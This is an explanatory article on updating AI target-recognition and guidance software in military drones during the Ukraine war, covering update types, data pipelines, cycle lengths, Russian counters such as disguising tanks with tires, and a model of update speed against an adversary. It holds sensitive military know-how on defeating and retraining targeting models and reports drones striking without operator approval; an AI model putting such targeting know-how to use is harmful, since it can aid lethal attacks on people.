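# Updating Military AI in the Field to Stay Ahead of an Adversary

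## Why fixed behavior can be exploited, and the ways a fielded system can change

Field updating of military AI means changing the software, data or trained models inside a weapon or sensor after soldiers have begun to use it. Like any software maker, armed forces update to repair faults and add functions, but they also face an adversary who studies the system and adapts to it. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, contrasted this with self-driving cars in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), a public discussion with US military technology chiefs. A stop sign that is red this week will be red next week, but an enemy's tactics may change.

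These systems include reconnaissance drones, attack drones and underwater vehicles that hunt for mines. Few are fully autonomous weapons, which US policy defines as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. More often, the machine does only part of the job. Ukrainian drone pilots, for example, commonly pick the target on a video screen and let software fly the last stretch.

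### What a drone's software consists of

A small attack drone carries several kinds of software. Flight control software, such as the free, open-source ArduPilot, runs on a circuit board called the flight controller and keeps the aircraft stable and on course. Radio and navigation software handles the link to the operator and works out the drone's position. The target recognition model is a neural network that finds and classifies objects in camera images. Its behavior comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted by training on example pictures, rather than from rules written by an engineer. Settings are values that a crew can change without changing the code, such as radio frequencies, the points along a route, or the minimum confidence required for the model to mark something as a tank.

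In the following sections, "model" means the trained network alone. A "version" is the exact combination of code, model and settings that a system runs at a given time.

These parts can come from different makers. CSIS's March 2025 study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes ZIR, a module about the size of a bar of soap that contains a camera, a computer and a pretrained model. When fitted to an ordinary drone, the module can identify targets such as infantry, trucks, artillery and tanks, and lock on from 1 km away.

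Electronic warfare is a major reason for putting such a model on board. It includes jamming, deceiving or intercepting radio and navigation signals, and protecting one's own. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) divides it into attack, protection and support, where support means identifying and cataloguing emissions. A jammer drowns out the operator's signal by broadcasting at high power on the band the drone uses. Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of 200 to 300 m, so that the link fails during the final approach. A drone that has locked on to its target from outside that radius can finish the attack without the link. According to CSIS, this kind of autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. However, an enemy who can no longer stop the drone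 by breaking its radio link has good reason to attack the ability of its camera and software to recognize targets.

### Why a fixed version is easier to counter

If nobody changes a model's weights, it always gives the same image the same label, on every drone that carries it. Real images vary with angle, light and distance, so a disguise may work only some of the time, but its success rate should be about the same against every copy of the model.

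That makes the enemy's work easier. One unit finds a counter that makes attacks miss, either by trial and error or by testing on a captured drone. It then shares the counter, and every other unit can use it without repeating the search. The mapping time runs from the start of the first search until the counter has spread. Encryption helps only in part. It makes onboard software hard to copy, which CSIS counts as a real Ukrainian advantage, but troops under attack don't need the code to see which vehicles the drones hit and which they pass over.

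The American company Skydio had this problem with radio frequencies in Ukraine. Its X2 drone operated on static frequencies because it followed US military requirements from the early 2010s, when the military expected to fight in places like Iraq and Afghanistan, with little or no jamming. Russian jamming cut the X2's communications and range, and the drone's reputation among Ukrainian forces suffered. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024, and the company used what they learned in a different aircraft, the X10D.

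### The running example: tires on tanks

In May 2025, lawyers and technical experts at a symposium co-hosted by the Lieber Institute at West Point worked through scenarios set in 2040 (*Future of Warfare and Law Series*, 2025). In one scenario, described in Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, an enemy puts tires on its tanks, the friendly force's sensors no longer recognize them as military targets, and a software update follows.

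The case is hypothetical, but Russia did something similar in 2023, when it began laying tires on the wings and bodies of bombers at its Engels-2 air base. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) connects this with missiles whose seekers, the sensors in the nose, compare the scene below with stored data. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said at the CSIS event that many computer-vision models have difficulty with an aircraft that has tires on its wings, but she gave no figures. How well the tires protect an aircraft depends on the weapon, and The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* called their effectiveness unknown.

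A pilot watching live video may well recognize a tank with tires on it, so the disguise helps mainly when the model searches alone or when people check only what the model has marked.

### Five kinds of change

A force whose drones miss the disguised tanks can change several different things. The times below are rough and leave out testing and approval.

| Kind of change | Who makes it | How fast | What it leaves unchanged |
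|---|---|---|---|
| New settings or threat data | Crews and technicians; intelligence staff for threat data | Minutes to days | Code, model, hardware |
| Software patch | The maker's programmers, or engineers working with a unit | Days to weeks | Model, hardware |
| Offline-retrained model | A data team at a company or ministry | Days to months | Most code, hardware |
| On-device learning | The system itself, within limits its developers set | Seconds to hours | Code, hardware, and other copies unless they share what they learn |
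| New hardware | The manufacturer | Weeks to years | Often the model |

**New settings or threat data.** A crew could lower the confidence at which the model marks an object as a tank. The model would then catch more disguised tanks, but it would also mark more tractors and sheds as tanks. Threat data are the reference files that software consults, such as a list of known radar signals or the stored image library of an image-matching seeker. Adding images of tire-covered aircraft to that library might be enough for the seeker to recognize them. A neural network has no such library to extend, so a weapon that uses one can need a different fix for the same tires.

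**A software patch** rewrites program code. It can add a function such as cruise control, which VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, uses to hold a drone's altitude, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that Russian developers similarly use new software, along with small changes to the airframe, to turn one proven design into an attack, reconnaissance or cargo drone. Against the tires, a patch could show the operator every large vehicle-sized object, labeled or not, but the model would keep its blind spot because its weights would not change.

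**Offline retraining** means training a new model away from the battlefield and then installing it as a fixed version. It is the obvious answer to the tires. Ukrainian companies tend to train small models on small datasets, partly because these run on cheap chips and partly because engineers can retrain them quickly. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new drone type, after which its team upgrades the listening stations remotely. Teaching the US Navy's underwater drones to recognize a new type of mine used to take up to six months. The contractor, Domino Data Lab, says it now takes days, according to *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026), but the Navy did not immediately comment on that figure. Once installed, a retrained model is as fixed as the one it replaced, so the enemy can start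 searching again for ways to exploit it.

**On-device learning** means that a fielded system changes its own model or parameters in response to what it encounters. The survey *What changes after deployment?* (2026) gives the reason for doing this: models trained offline often do worse in the field, because the data there rarely match their training data. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) proposes that a machine store slightly unfamiliar cases that it handled successfully, without an operator labeling them. It also warns that naive updating in place can erase what a model learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A drone that mistakes a tank disguised with tires for clutter would not store it as a tank unless an operator or another sensor corrected the error.

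Autonomy does not require on-device learning, though the two are easy to confuse. Ukrainian technicians who examined Russia's V2U drone found computing power on board but no parts for an operator's radio link, and Bondar judges that it probably operates with full autonomy. A drone can choose its own targets like this with a model that never changes in flight. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that people still have to modify and train the models in Russian and Ukrainian drones for new conditions.

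**New hardware** can remove a weakness that software cannot fix. The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, notes that Russia was the first to field fiber-optic drones at scale. These drones trail a thin cable to the operator, so they have no radio link to jam. A thermal camera might detect the warm engine of a tank covered in tires. But hardware changes are slow, and even fitting a finished ZIR module to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month. A new airframe that uses the old recognition model also keeps that model's blind spots.

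### The seven steps of an update

If the force decides to retrain, training takes up only part of the update cycle, which is the time from one fielded version to the next.

1. **Notice the failure.** Someone has to spot tanks on the video that the model left unmarked. A missed tank sets off no alarm, so a crew may take an empty screen for an empty field.

2. **Collect data.** The team gathers images of tanks with tires on them and labels each one. Attack drones do not come back and jamming interrupts their video, so usable images may be scarce at first.

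3. **Retrain.** Engineers add the new images to the old ones and train the model again. With too few examples it may come to treat the tires themselves as the mark of a tank, and start flagging scrapyards.

4. **Test.** The team runs the new model on images that it kept out of training. Avengers, a group in Ukraine's defense ministry, maintains a separate test set that includes tanks in different colors, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. A team in a hurry may test only the tires and overlook a regression, meaning something that worked in the old version and fails in the new one.

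5. **Approve.** A commander, a program office or a legal adviser accepts the new version for use. If every request goes to one central office, as McKee and Colclough say of the US Army's legal reviews in the Lieber Institute article, the queue there can outlast the tactic that prompted the update.

6. **Deliver.** The new model travels to the drones by radio link, cable or memory card. Units under jamming or far from a supply point may get it days after the others, if they get it at all.

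7. **Confirm installation.** Each unit checks which version its drones now run. A drone that sat in a crate during the update still has the old model, and a crew that does not know this will trust it to find tanks it cannot recognize.

Central Command has tried to shorten the early steps by giving them to the people who notice the problem. DefenseScoop reported that the command wanted a tool ordinary staff could use to produce a working vision model in seven days or less. For a trial planned for October 2024, it chose five vendors from about 100 applicants and assigned their tools to five groups of users, who would have to work without the vendors' engineers. Seven days is still slow compared with the updates "sometimes in hours" that McKee and Colclough call for, and it doesn't include the time needed to approve the model or deliver it to every drone.

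Moore worried that if adapting the model to the tires takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and the model will fail again. The enemy can make that change without training or testing anything. At the same event, Allen relayed the view of Kateryna Bondar, who studies the war in Ukraine for CSIS, that Russian tactics change every week and a model that does not change with them will not work.

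## How drones are updated in the war in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both change their drones constantly and keep the details secret. Ukraine's system is easier to follow because its defense ministry describes what it offers so that companies and allied governments will use its data. Ministry web pages and interviews with drone makers explain fairly well how battlefield footage becomes a trained model. Less is public about how that model gets onto drones and how crews find out whether it works.

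### From a missed tank to a new version

Suppose that Russian tanks covered in tires appear in front of a Ukrainian brigade, and the recognition software stops marking them. The failure will be on video, because reconnaissance crews stream their footage through VEZHA, a video service in Delta, the Ukrainian military's shared battlefield map. According to CSIS, several operators can watch the same stream and log what they see, and each entry goes onto the map with screenshots. An operator who logs a tank that the software missed has supplied the example engineers need most, a picture of the failure together with the right answer.

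VEZHA uses AI to rank video streams by how much is happening in them, so footage of seemingly empty fields drops to the bottom. If the model misses the disguised tanks, it may rank footage of them low too, so fewer people will see it and notice the mistake.

Someone then has to label the footage. The ministry's Avengers team relied on volunteers and private companies for much of this work, so it wrote common rules on matters such as image resolution and season. Without them, one labeler might outline only the tank while another included its tires, and the model would learn from contradictory examples.

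The ministry or a guidance software company can retrain the models. A drone maker can request footage that matches its product, for instance in flight altitude and camera type, and train its model inside the ministry's protected computing environment. CSIS reports that small specialized models have analyzed drone video much more accurately than a single general model. But one new disguise can require several new models, and each maker works at its own pace. Tires, for example, look different through a thermal camera than through a cheap daylight camera.

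Updates are easiest to install on equipment that stays in one place, such as Zvook's listening stations. Attack drones are harder to update. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module with a camera and a small computer that costs about $50 to $100. Dozens of drone manufacturers build it into their products, so the modules that need an update are spread across factories, depots and dugouts.

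Drone makers rarely explain publicly how they update modules that have left the factory, but the hardware limits the options. Flight controllers that run ArduPilot normally receive new firmware through a USB cable, and small computers such as the Raspberry Pi usually boot from a memory card. A unit's workshop can update both on a bench, one drone at a time. Updating by radio would save that labor, but would only work for drones that are switched on and out of range of jammers. Attackers have also targeted the distribution of drone firmware, as a later section describes.

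A force may never update the one-way drones it already has. Ukraine made 4.5 million drones in 2025, or about 375,000 a month, according to Euronews (2026). A factory can put the new version into the next batch while crews use up the drones they have. A unit may then fly both versions for a few weeks.

Someone has to fly a drone to confirm that it works. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which its maker, The Fourth Law, tests every day. In a field outside Kyiv, an employee drove a car along a dirt road. The pilot selected the car, saw a red flash on the monitor confirming the lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew to the car by itself. A brigade could run the same check, without explosives, on one or two drones from each delivery to confirm that the camera, computer and flight controller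 work together. The check would not show whether the model recognizes a tank covered in tires unless the crew put tires on a wreck.

### Ukraine's data collections and the A1 center

In 2022, the Avengers team trained its models on video from fixed cameras beside major roads because Russian columns were using those roads. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, that traffic stopped in most areas and the models became much less useful. The team switched to drone footage, in which vehicles appear at many angles and sizes, and began to build a standard collection of footage that others could use.

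Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that that collection has 5 million labeled frames, most of them from Delta. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defenses, infantry, and aerial targets such as the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Companies get access through the Avengers Labs platform after signing a license agreement. The ministry rejects companies that own businesses in Russia, are under sanctions, or have owners or managers with ties to Russia.

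The ministry also uses the collection itself. A detection system trained on it processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, by the ministry's count, detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the ministry counted the targets. The true share may be lower, because the total can't include a tank that neither the software nor a human noticed. The ministry gives no false alarm rate either. UNITED24 Media reports in *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* that the AI can detect Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds, but detection time doesn't measure its accuracy.

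A separate collection, the Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on aerial targets, with ordinary and thermal images taken in different weather and at different times of day. Companies use it mainly to train interceptor drones, which ram or blow up other drones in flight. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The American data-analysis company Palantir helped create the Dataroom. Palantir also keeps a small local team in Kyiv that adapts its software to front-line needs, as The Insider reported in *General AI* (2026).

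In March 2026 Ukraine also opened its data to allies' AI models through a platform meant to let them train without access to sensitive material, according to The Star's *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). On August 24, the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology* (2026) announced British access to Avengers Labs. Private archives are growing too, and Hale's *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (2026) reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would train drone models on 500,000 hours of war footage.

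An archive's date matters more than its size for recognizing the tank with tires, though. Half a million hours of video recorded before the disguise appeared contain no examples of it. The ministry's constant supply of new video is more useful, provided that someone quickly labels the few minutes that show the disguise.

In 2026 the ministry set up the Defense AI Center "A1" with support from the British government, to turn battlefield experience into new technology faster. The ministry's page *Defense AI Center “A1”* names data processing as the center's main focus and also lists simulated environments for testing, computing infrastructure, and tools that units can use immediately. A second ministry page, *Artificial intelligence in warfare*, describes plans for AI that would let drones and ground robots operate under jamming and without GPS.

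The center's best-known product so far, SPECTR, is for headquarters rather than drones. It analyzes battlefield data and predicts Russian maneuvers, and the center was testing it in September 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces*. If the simulated environments work as planned, they could help most with testing, because a team could run a new model against many disguises before risking a crew. The ministry has not said how much time this saves.

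### How long a cycle takes

The most quoted cycle lengths come from an article that David Kirichenko, a researcher who has spent time with Ukrainian units, wrote for The Strategist in autumn 2025. He named no source for the figures in the article, which also appeared in Open Forum as *Brains v brutality*. An older estimate comes from an electronic warfare conference that Breaking Defense covered in *'They're also learning'* (2023). The speakers included Air Commodore Blythe Crawford, who ran the Royal Air Force's Air and Space Warfare Centre, and Iaroslav Kalinin, a Ukrainian reserve officer and technology entrepreneur.

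Three figures are more recent. Nikolaus Lang of the consulting firm BCG gave one to Euronews. Maria Berlinska, who heads the Ukrainian project Victory Drones, gave another at a forum in Kyiv, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. Elina Ribakova and Lucas Risinger gave the third in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, and the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, quoted it in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*.

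| Figure | Period | Given by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 months | 2022 | Kirichenko, The Strategist | How long a new battlefield technology stayed in service before something replaced it |
| 5 to 6 months | 2023 | Kirichenko | The same |
| 3 to 4 months | 2024 | Kirichenko | The same |
| 4 to 6 weeks | Early 2025 | Kirichenko | The same |
| 8 weeks | Late 2023 | Crawford, Breaking Defense | Time a developer has between version 1.1 and version 1.2 |
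| 2 months | Late 2023 | Kalinin, Breaking Defense | Time until a current drone is obsolete |
| 3 to 6 months | April 2026 | Lang, Euronews | How often drones "evolve technologically" |
| "Within weeks" | June 2026 | Ribakova and Risinger, CFR | Time from a prototype to use at the front |
| Several months | September 2026 | Berlinska, UNITED24 Media | How quickly technology at the front can change |

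None of these figures measures a full update cycle. Kirichenko's series covers any new technology, including antennas, airframes and recognition models. A technology may also leave service because the enemy found a counter or because the maker had a better product.

That helps explain why two figures for 2023 look so different. Crawford was talking about how often a developer must issue a new version, while Kirichenko estimated how long the underlying technology lasts. Both could be right, since a drone that stays useful for five or six months and is updated every eight weeks goes through about three versions.

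The 2026 figures don't show that updates have slowed, even though most are longer than the four to six weeks of early 2025. They measure different things, and none covers software alone. Someone who says that drones evolve every three to six months may mean new engines and airframes, and may not count a retrained model.

Official approval can take longer than any of these cycles. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads Dignitas Ukraine, a nonprofit that supplies the army with technology, told Kirichenko that a mobile drone repair workshop took nine months to certify, even though her team had written the criteria. Ukraine has since become much faster at approving new drones. Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* in October that the country was approving two to three new models every day.

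That pace creates work later. Kirichenko says Ukraine's decentralized buying has produced a zoo of incompatible systems. If fifty drone types carry some form of target recognition, engineers may have to adapt and test the same fix many times, and some small manufacturers will never apply it.

### How well AI guidance performs

The most optimistic figures come from a March 2025 CSIS study, which reported that the range at which drones recognize targets had grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. The study is also the source of the rise in strike success mentioned earlier, from 10–20 to 70–80 percent. CSIS based it on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The interviewees knew the systems first-hand, but the manufacturers also had products to sell. The study does not give counts of flights and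 hits to support these figures.

The size of the gain depends on the comparison. CSIS says the software makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, though the ranges it reports imply 3.5 to 8 times. It also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without the software, so the 70 to 80 percent success rate with it is only 1.4 to 2.7 times theirs. The software therefore helps average pilots most, which is still valuable to an army that has to train thousands of them.

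A successful strike does not always destroy the target. Ukrainian forces expect these drones to land within what they call a reasonable radius, so a drone is likely to hit a tank but not necessarily where its armor is thin.

The success rate also depends on which flights are counted. If a brigade launches 100 drones, loses 50 before they lock on to a target, and hits with 38 of the rest, its success rate is 76 percent measured from lock-on and 38 percent measured from launch. CSIS does not specify which measure it uses.

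Three months later the Institute for the Study of War was much less optimistic, finding that neither side had used AI drones at scale as of early June 2025. One Ukrainian manufacturer, who had tested drones with machine vision for almost two years, called the technology "raw". He said that guidance usually worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances but had trouble following moving targets. He also said that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognize targets at 500 m, which is half the average combat range in the CSIS study.

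Both accounts may be accurate, since they probably describe different equipment. A good digital camera can pick out a truck at a distance where a cheap analog one shows a few gray dots. CSIS also reported that Ukraine began buying only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones built that year. So a few good modules could perform very well even if the typical front-line pilot never saw one.

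By autumn 2026 the Institute's finding was out of date. NPR reported in late October that dozens of Ukrainian military units use the Lupynis drone. After a human selects the target, the drone's computer steers it for the last 500 m. The defense ministry says that dozens of AI and computer-vision systems are in use on the front line, and it aims to put such software on every drone there. Many crews now use AI guidance routinely, but not all do. The 500 m figure is not a measured recognition range, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement between 500 m and 1 km.

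Failures leave less evidence than successes, which is a problem for all of these figures. A drone that loses its link stops sending video, and neither army has much reason to publish its misses. Companies whose guidance never worked have mostly gone out of business or moved on, so researchers interview the ones that remain. Repetition can also make one claim look like several. For example, Kirichenko's cycle lengths appear in two publications but are a single estimate.

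The missing failures also affect the models. Most frames in the Avengers collection come from Delta, so they show targets that somebody recognized, filmed by drones whose video got through. The collection probably has too few of the cases guidance software is meant to handle, such as the view from a jammed drone or a tank hidden so well that every observer missed it. A test set drawn from the same video would have the same gap, so a model could score well on it and still fail at the front.

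### Russia's updates and counters

Russia began putting machine vision on drones at about the same time as Ukraine and had similar trouble. Its Lancet-3 attack drone gained automatic target lock in the second half of 2023. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locks on to an armored vehicle but turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. Russian developers kept working on machine vision while also producing fiber-optic drones. The Institute for the Study of War interprets this as a way to gain an advantage without waiting for machine vision to mature.

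In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target after an operator has chosen it. The same month, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist observed a group of six Russian drones with wings painted different colors so that the drones could recognize one another. According to the Institute, Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones of this second type a day, in groups of two to six. These drones reportedly found and selected targets themselves and struck without an operator's approval.

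Russian engineers also update drones to defeat Ukrainian defenses. After Ukraine invested in interceptor drones, Russia began mass-producing Supercam reconnaissance drones with radio detectors that sense an approaching interceptor and automatically start evasive maneuvers. Kirichenko reports in Open Forum that other Russian drones have received similar systems since late 2024, including jammers and machine-vision cameras.

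The longer-range weapons have changed most in 2026. A November study by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), traces part of this work to 2023, when a co-founder of the drone maker Albatros told Russia's defense ministry about talks with an AI team on a guidance system for small attack drones. The study reports that Russia now uses drones and missiles that navigate without satellites and keep homing in on a target after the operator's link fails. Ukrainian intelligence reports that some can also search for and choose targets themselves.

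In the December 5 issue of her newsletter, Kryzhanivska reported that these systems run on a Raspberry Pi 4 or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100, so they do not need rare parts. Russia can improve the software on one type of drone and then install it on another.

Programmers partly decide what such a drone does when it is jammed. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, told the *Financial Times* that the standard program makes a jammed drone keep searching for a target as long as it has fuel, and that with a different algorithm it strikes anywhere. A Ukrainian summary of that report, *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), describes growing use of AI target detection in attacks on Kyiv. On December 3 a jet-powered drone hit the roof of a shopping center there and killed at least four people. Public reports do not establish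 whether its software chose the building.

Russia also has to learn whether an update worked, but one-way drones that fly without a link can't transmit the results. Russia recently sent about 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, believes that Russia uses these daytime attacks partly to calibrate camera guidance, and that it collects pictures of the damage from residents' online posts to see the results.

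Luzghin infers Russia's motive from the pattern of its attacks, but that pattern has other explanations. Daylight attacks also exhaust air defense crews and bring Kyiv to a standstill, as Meduza described in *Russia is wearing down Kyiv's air defenses with near-daily drone attacks* (2026). Still, the method Luzghin describes would work even if Russia did not plan the attacks for that purpose.

At the 2023 conference, Crawford described innovation as bottom-up in Ukraine and top-down in Russia. Ukrainian soldiers reconfigure their own drones, while Russia chooses a few effective designs and builds them in large numbers. In 2025 the Institute thought that Moscow's growing control over volunteer developers might slow Russia down, and that Russia still lacked a counterpart to Delta for gathering training data. The attacks of autumn 2026 suggest that central control has not prevented rapid change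 in long-range drones. Central control even makes updating simpler, because one new version fits a large part of the fleet, but it also means that a Ukrainian counter to that version works against just as many drones.

### What software did and what hardware did

Many of the war's best-known adaptations, including fiber-optic drones, had little to do with AI. Russia responded to interceptor drones by building faster, jet-powered drones, and retraining a model could not have given the older drones that speed. Vivdych (2026) explains in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* that the faster drones threaten the cheap layer that makes Ukraine's air defense affordable, though they don't beat its missile defenses.

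Jamming has pushed both sides to change hardware and software together. Russia's newer long-range drones follow a programmed route, so Ukraine has to jam their satellite navigation instead of an operator's link. In *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*, Mukhina (2026) reported in September that Beskrestnov had warned Russia would respond with 20-element antennas. Such an antenna compares how a signal arrives at each element and cancels whatever comes from a jammer's direction. In principle, an array of *n* elements can cancel *n* − 1 separate jammers, so 20 elements could cancel up to 19. A software update might improve how the antenna's processor cancels signals, but adding elements requires new hardware.

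A crew may be able to change a drone's radio frequency in software, just by altering a setting, but only if the radio can transmit on the new frequency. Skydio's X2 could not adapt enough, so the company responded with a different aircraft. The radios on Quantum Systems' Vector reconnaissance drone, by contrast, search for a free frequency and switch to it when jamming begins.

Demonstrations are also hard to interpret when a drone has both new software and better radios. In 2024 the American company Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in Ukraine against seven powerful jammers at once. The drone passed, and on a later flight it went 95 km into contested territory and located a battery of anti-aircraft missiles. It carried software that estimates its position without GPS, which the company calls crucial. But the V-BATs that Shield AI had delivered earlier that year already had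 stronger radio links and could hop between frequencies. CSIS doesn't describe any flight with the new software switched off, so we can't tell how much of the result was due to the software and how much to the radios.

Russia's latest Geran-4, a jet-powered attack drone, poses the same difficulty. Kryzhanivska lists an additional autonomous navigation system, a magnetometer that makes the drone's inertial navigation more accurate, and a new warhead. If the new version does more damage, the cause might be better software or the new warhead.

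Zvook is the clearest case of success through software alone, since an update lets it recognize each new type of drone with the same microphones. Guidance modules also depend on hardware. Their software steers the drone through the jammed final stretch of its flight, but the drone needs a digital camera and a small computer, and many older drones have neither.

The effect of software updates is hardest to isolate in national statistics. At the beginning of summer 2026, Ukraine stopped only 50 to 60 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones. By early December, the rate was 77.4 percent, according to General Staff figures cited in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026). The share that got through had fallen by roughly half. Better recognition models probably helped, since Ukrainian companies train interceptors on images of these drones, and the defense ministry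 says that one developer has automated 95 percent of an interception. But Ukraine was also changing its weapons, and had shot down a jet-powered Geran with a laser. Measuring the software's contribution would require comparing the old and new versions on the same interceptors against the same drones, but the General Staff's rate combines results from every kind of weapon.

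## When faster updating helps: a model of the race

An opinion article in the Kyiv Independent states a popular lesson of the drone war, that "the aim of the game is to adapt, not perfect". National statistics can't confirm this for software, but a small calculation can show what would have to be true for faster updates to help. The calculation uses round numbers, so its results are illustrative and don't describe any real drone.

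### How often the enemy can exploit a weakness

Suppose that each version of a target recognition model has exactly one weakness, such as not recognizing tanks with tires on them. Three quantities decide how often the enemy can exploit it:

- *T* is the length of the update cycle.
- *m* is the mapping time, which the enemy needs to find the weakness and spread a counter to its own units.
- *q* is the carry-over, the chance that a weakness in one version is still there in the next.

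Each update removes the current weakness with probability 1 − *q*. When it does, a new weakness takes its place, and the enemy must find that one from scratch. If the weakness survives, the enemy keeps its progress. After *m* weeks of work on the same weakness, the enemy can exploit it until an update removes it.

With a mapping time of four weeks, an update every eight weeks and a carry-over of 0.5, the system is exploitable 75% of the time. In the first four weeks of each cycle, the enemy can exploit only a weakness that survived the latest update, which happens half the time. By the last four weeks, it has had enough time to find the current weakness, so the system is exploitable 100% of the time. The two periods are equally long, so the overall figure is the average of 50% and 100%.

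The general case works the same way. Let *k* be the number of whole update cycles that fit into the mapping time, which leaves a remainder of *m* − *kT*. Early in a cycle, until that remainder has passed, the enemy can exploit only a weakness that has survived at least *k* + 1 updates, and the chance of that is q^(k+1). Later in the cycle, *k* updates are enough, and the chance is q^k. Weighting the two by their shares of the cycle gives the long-run exposure:

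Share of time exploitable = q^k × [1 − (1 − q)(m − kT)/T]

With weekly updates, *k* is 4 and there is no remainder. The weakness must survive four updates before the enemy can use it, so at a carry-over of 0.5 the exposure is 0.5^4, or about 6%. The mapping time is four weeks throughout the table. The last column shows the effect of faulty releases, explained below.

| Update cycle | Exploitable, *q* = 0.5 | Exploitable, *q* = 0.9 | Out of action after bad releases |
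|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 75% | 95% | 0.2% |
| 4 weeks | 50% | 90% | 0.4% |
| 2 weeks | 25% | 81% | 0.7% |
| 1 week | 6% | 66% | 1.4% |
| 3.5 days | 0.4% | 43% | 2.9% |
| 1 day | Almost 0% | 5% | 10% |

Faster updating helps when updates remove weaknesses and the enemy is slow to find new ones. At a carry-over of 0.9, updating weekly instead of every eight weeks lowers exposure only from 95% to 66%. A force with that carry-over would need daily updates to match the exposure of one that updates weekly with a carry-over of 0.5.

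At a carry-over of 1, updating faster does not help. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight describe such cases in computer security in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*. A moving target defense keeps changing hidden details of a system, such as where a program stores things in memory, to make an attacker's knowledge out of date. If the attack does not depend on those details, changing them more often brings no advantage. Similarly, a net that catches a drone works whichever recognition model the drone carries.

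### What bad releases cost

Some updates break things. If 5% of releases disable the system for two days each, it will be down about 1.4% of the time with weekly releases (0.05 × 2/7) and 10% of the time with daily releases.

This creates a best cycle length. If a day out of action is as bad as a day of being exploitable, the two losses can be added. At a carry-over of 0.5, the total falls from about 75% of the time with eight-week updates to 8% with weekly ones. It reaches its minimum of about 3% with an update every three and a half days, then rises to 10% with daily updates. At a carry-over of 0.9, the best cycle is roughly a day, and the total is still about 15%.

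These numbers follow from the rule that a force should add updates until the next one would reduce exposure by less than it adds to the time out of action. If the force already makes *n* updates per mapping time, one more reduces exposure by (1 − q) × q^n. With a mapping time of 28 days, it also adds 0.05 × 2/28, or 0.36%, to the time out of action.

In practice, the failure rate probably rises as the cycle shortens, because a team that releases daily has less time to test. If skipped tests raised the share of bad releases from 5% to 15%, a team updating daily would lose nearly 30% of the time. A day lost to a faulty release may also be worse than a day lost to a disguise, because a disguise might save one tank in three, while a faulty release can ground every drone in a brigade. The best cycle would then be longer.

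Anderson and Mitchell give a similar warning in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*. They used two mathematical models of computer defense and found that a moving defense made the protected system less secure at some settings.

### Testing the assumptions

The table is based on the generous assumption that a weekly update is as likely to remove the weakness as one that took eight weeks to prepare. Suppose instead that the team does the same work as before but delivers it in eight weekly pieces, which together have a 50% chance of removing the weakness. Each piece then has a carry-over of about 0.92, and exposure falls only from 75% to 71%. Almost all of the benefit in the table therefore comes from doing more effective work per month rather than from delivering it more often.

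The web browser Firefox provides real data on this point. In 2011, Mozilla began releasing a new version every six weeks, while also maintaining a slow version that received little besides security fixes. *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis et al., 2014) compared the two. Each fast release changed about 10% of the code on average, but people rarely found the flaws in new code while that release was current. On average, 97% of the vulnerabilities affecting a version were either in older code or discovered only after a newer version had replaced it. For new code, then, the mapping time was usually longer than the update cycle.

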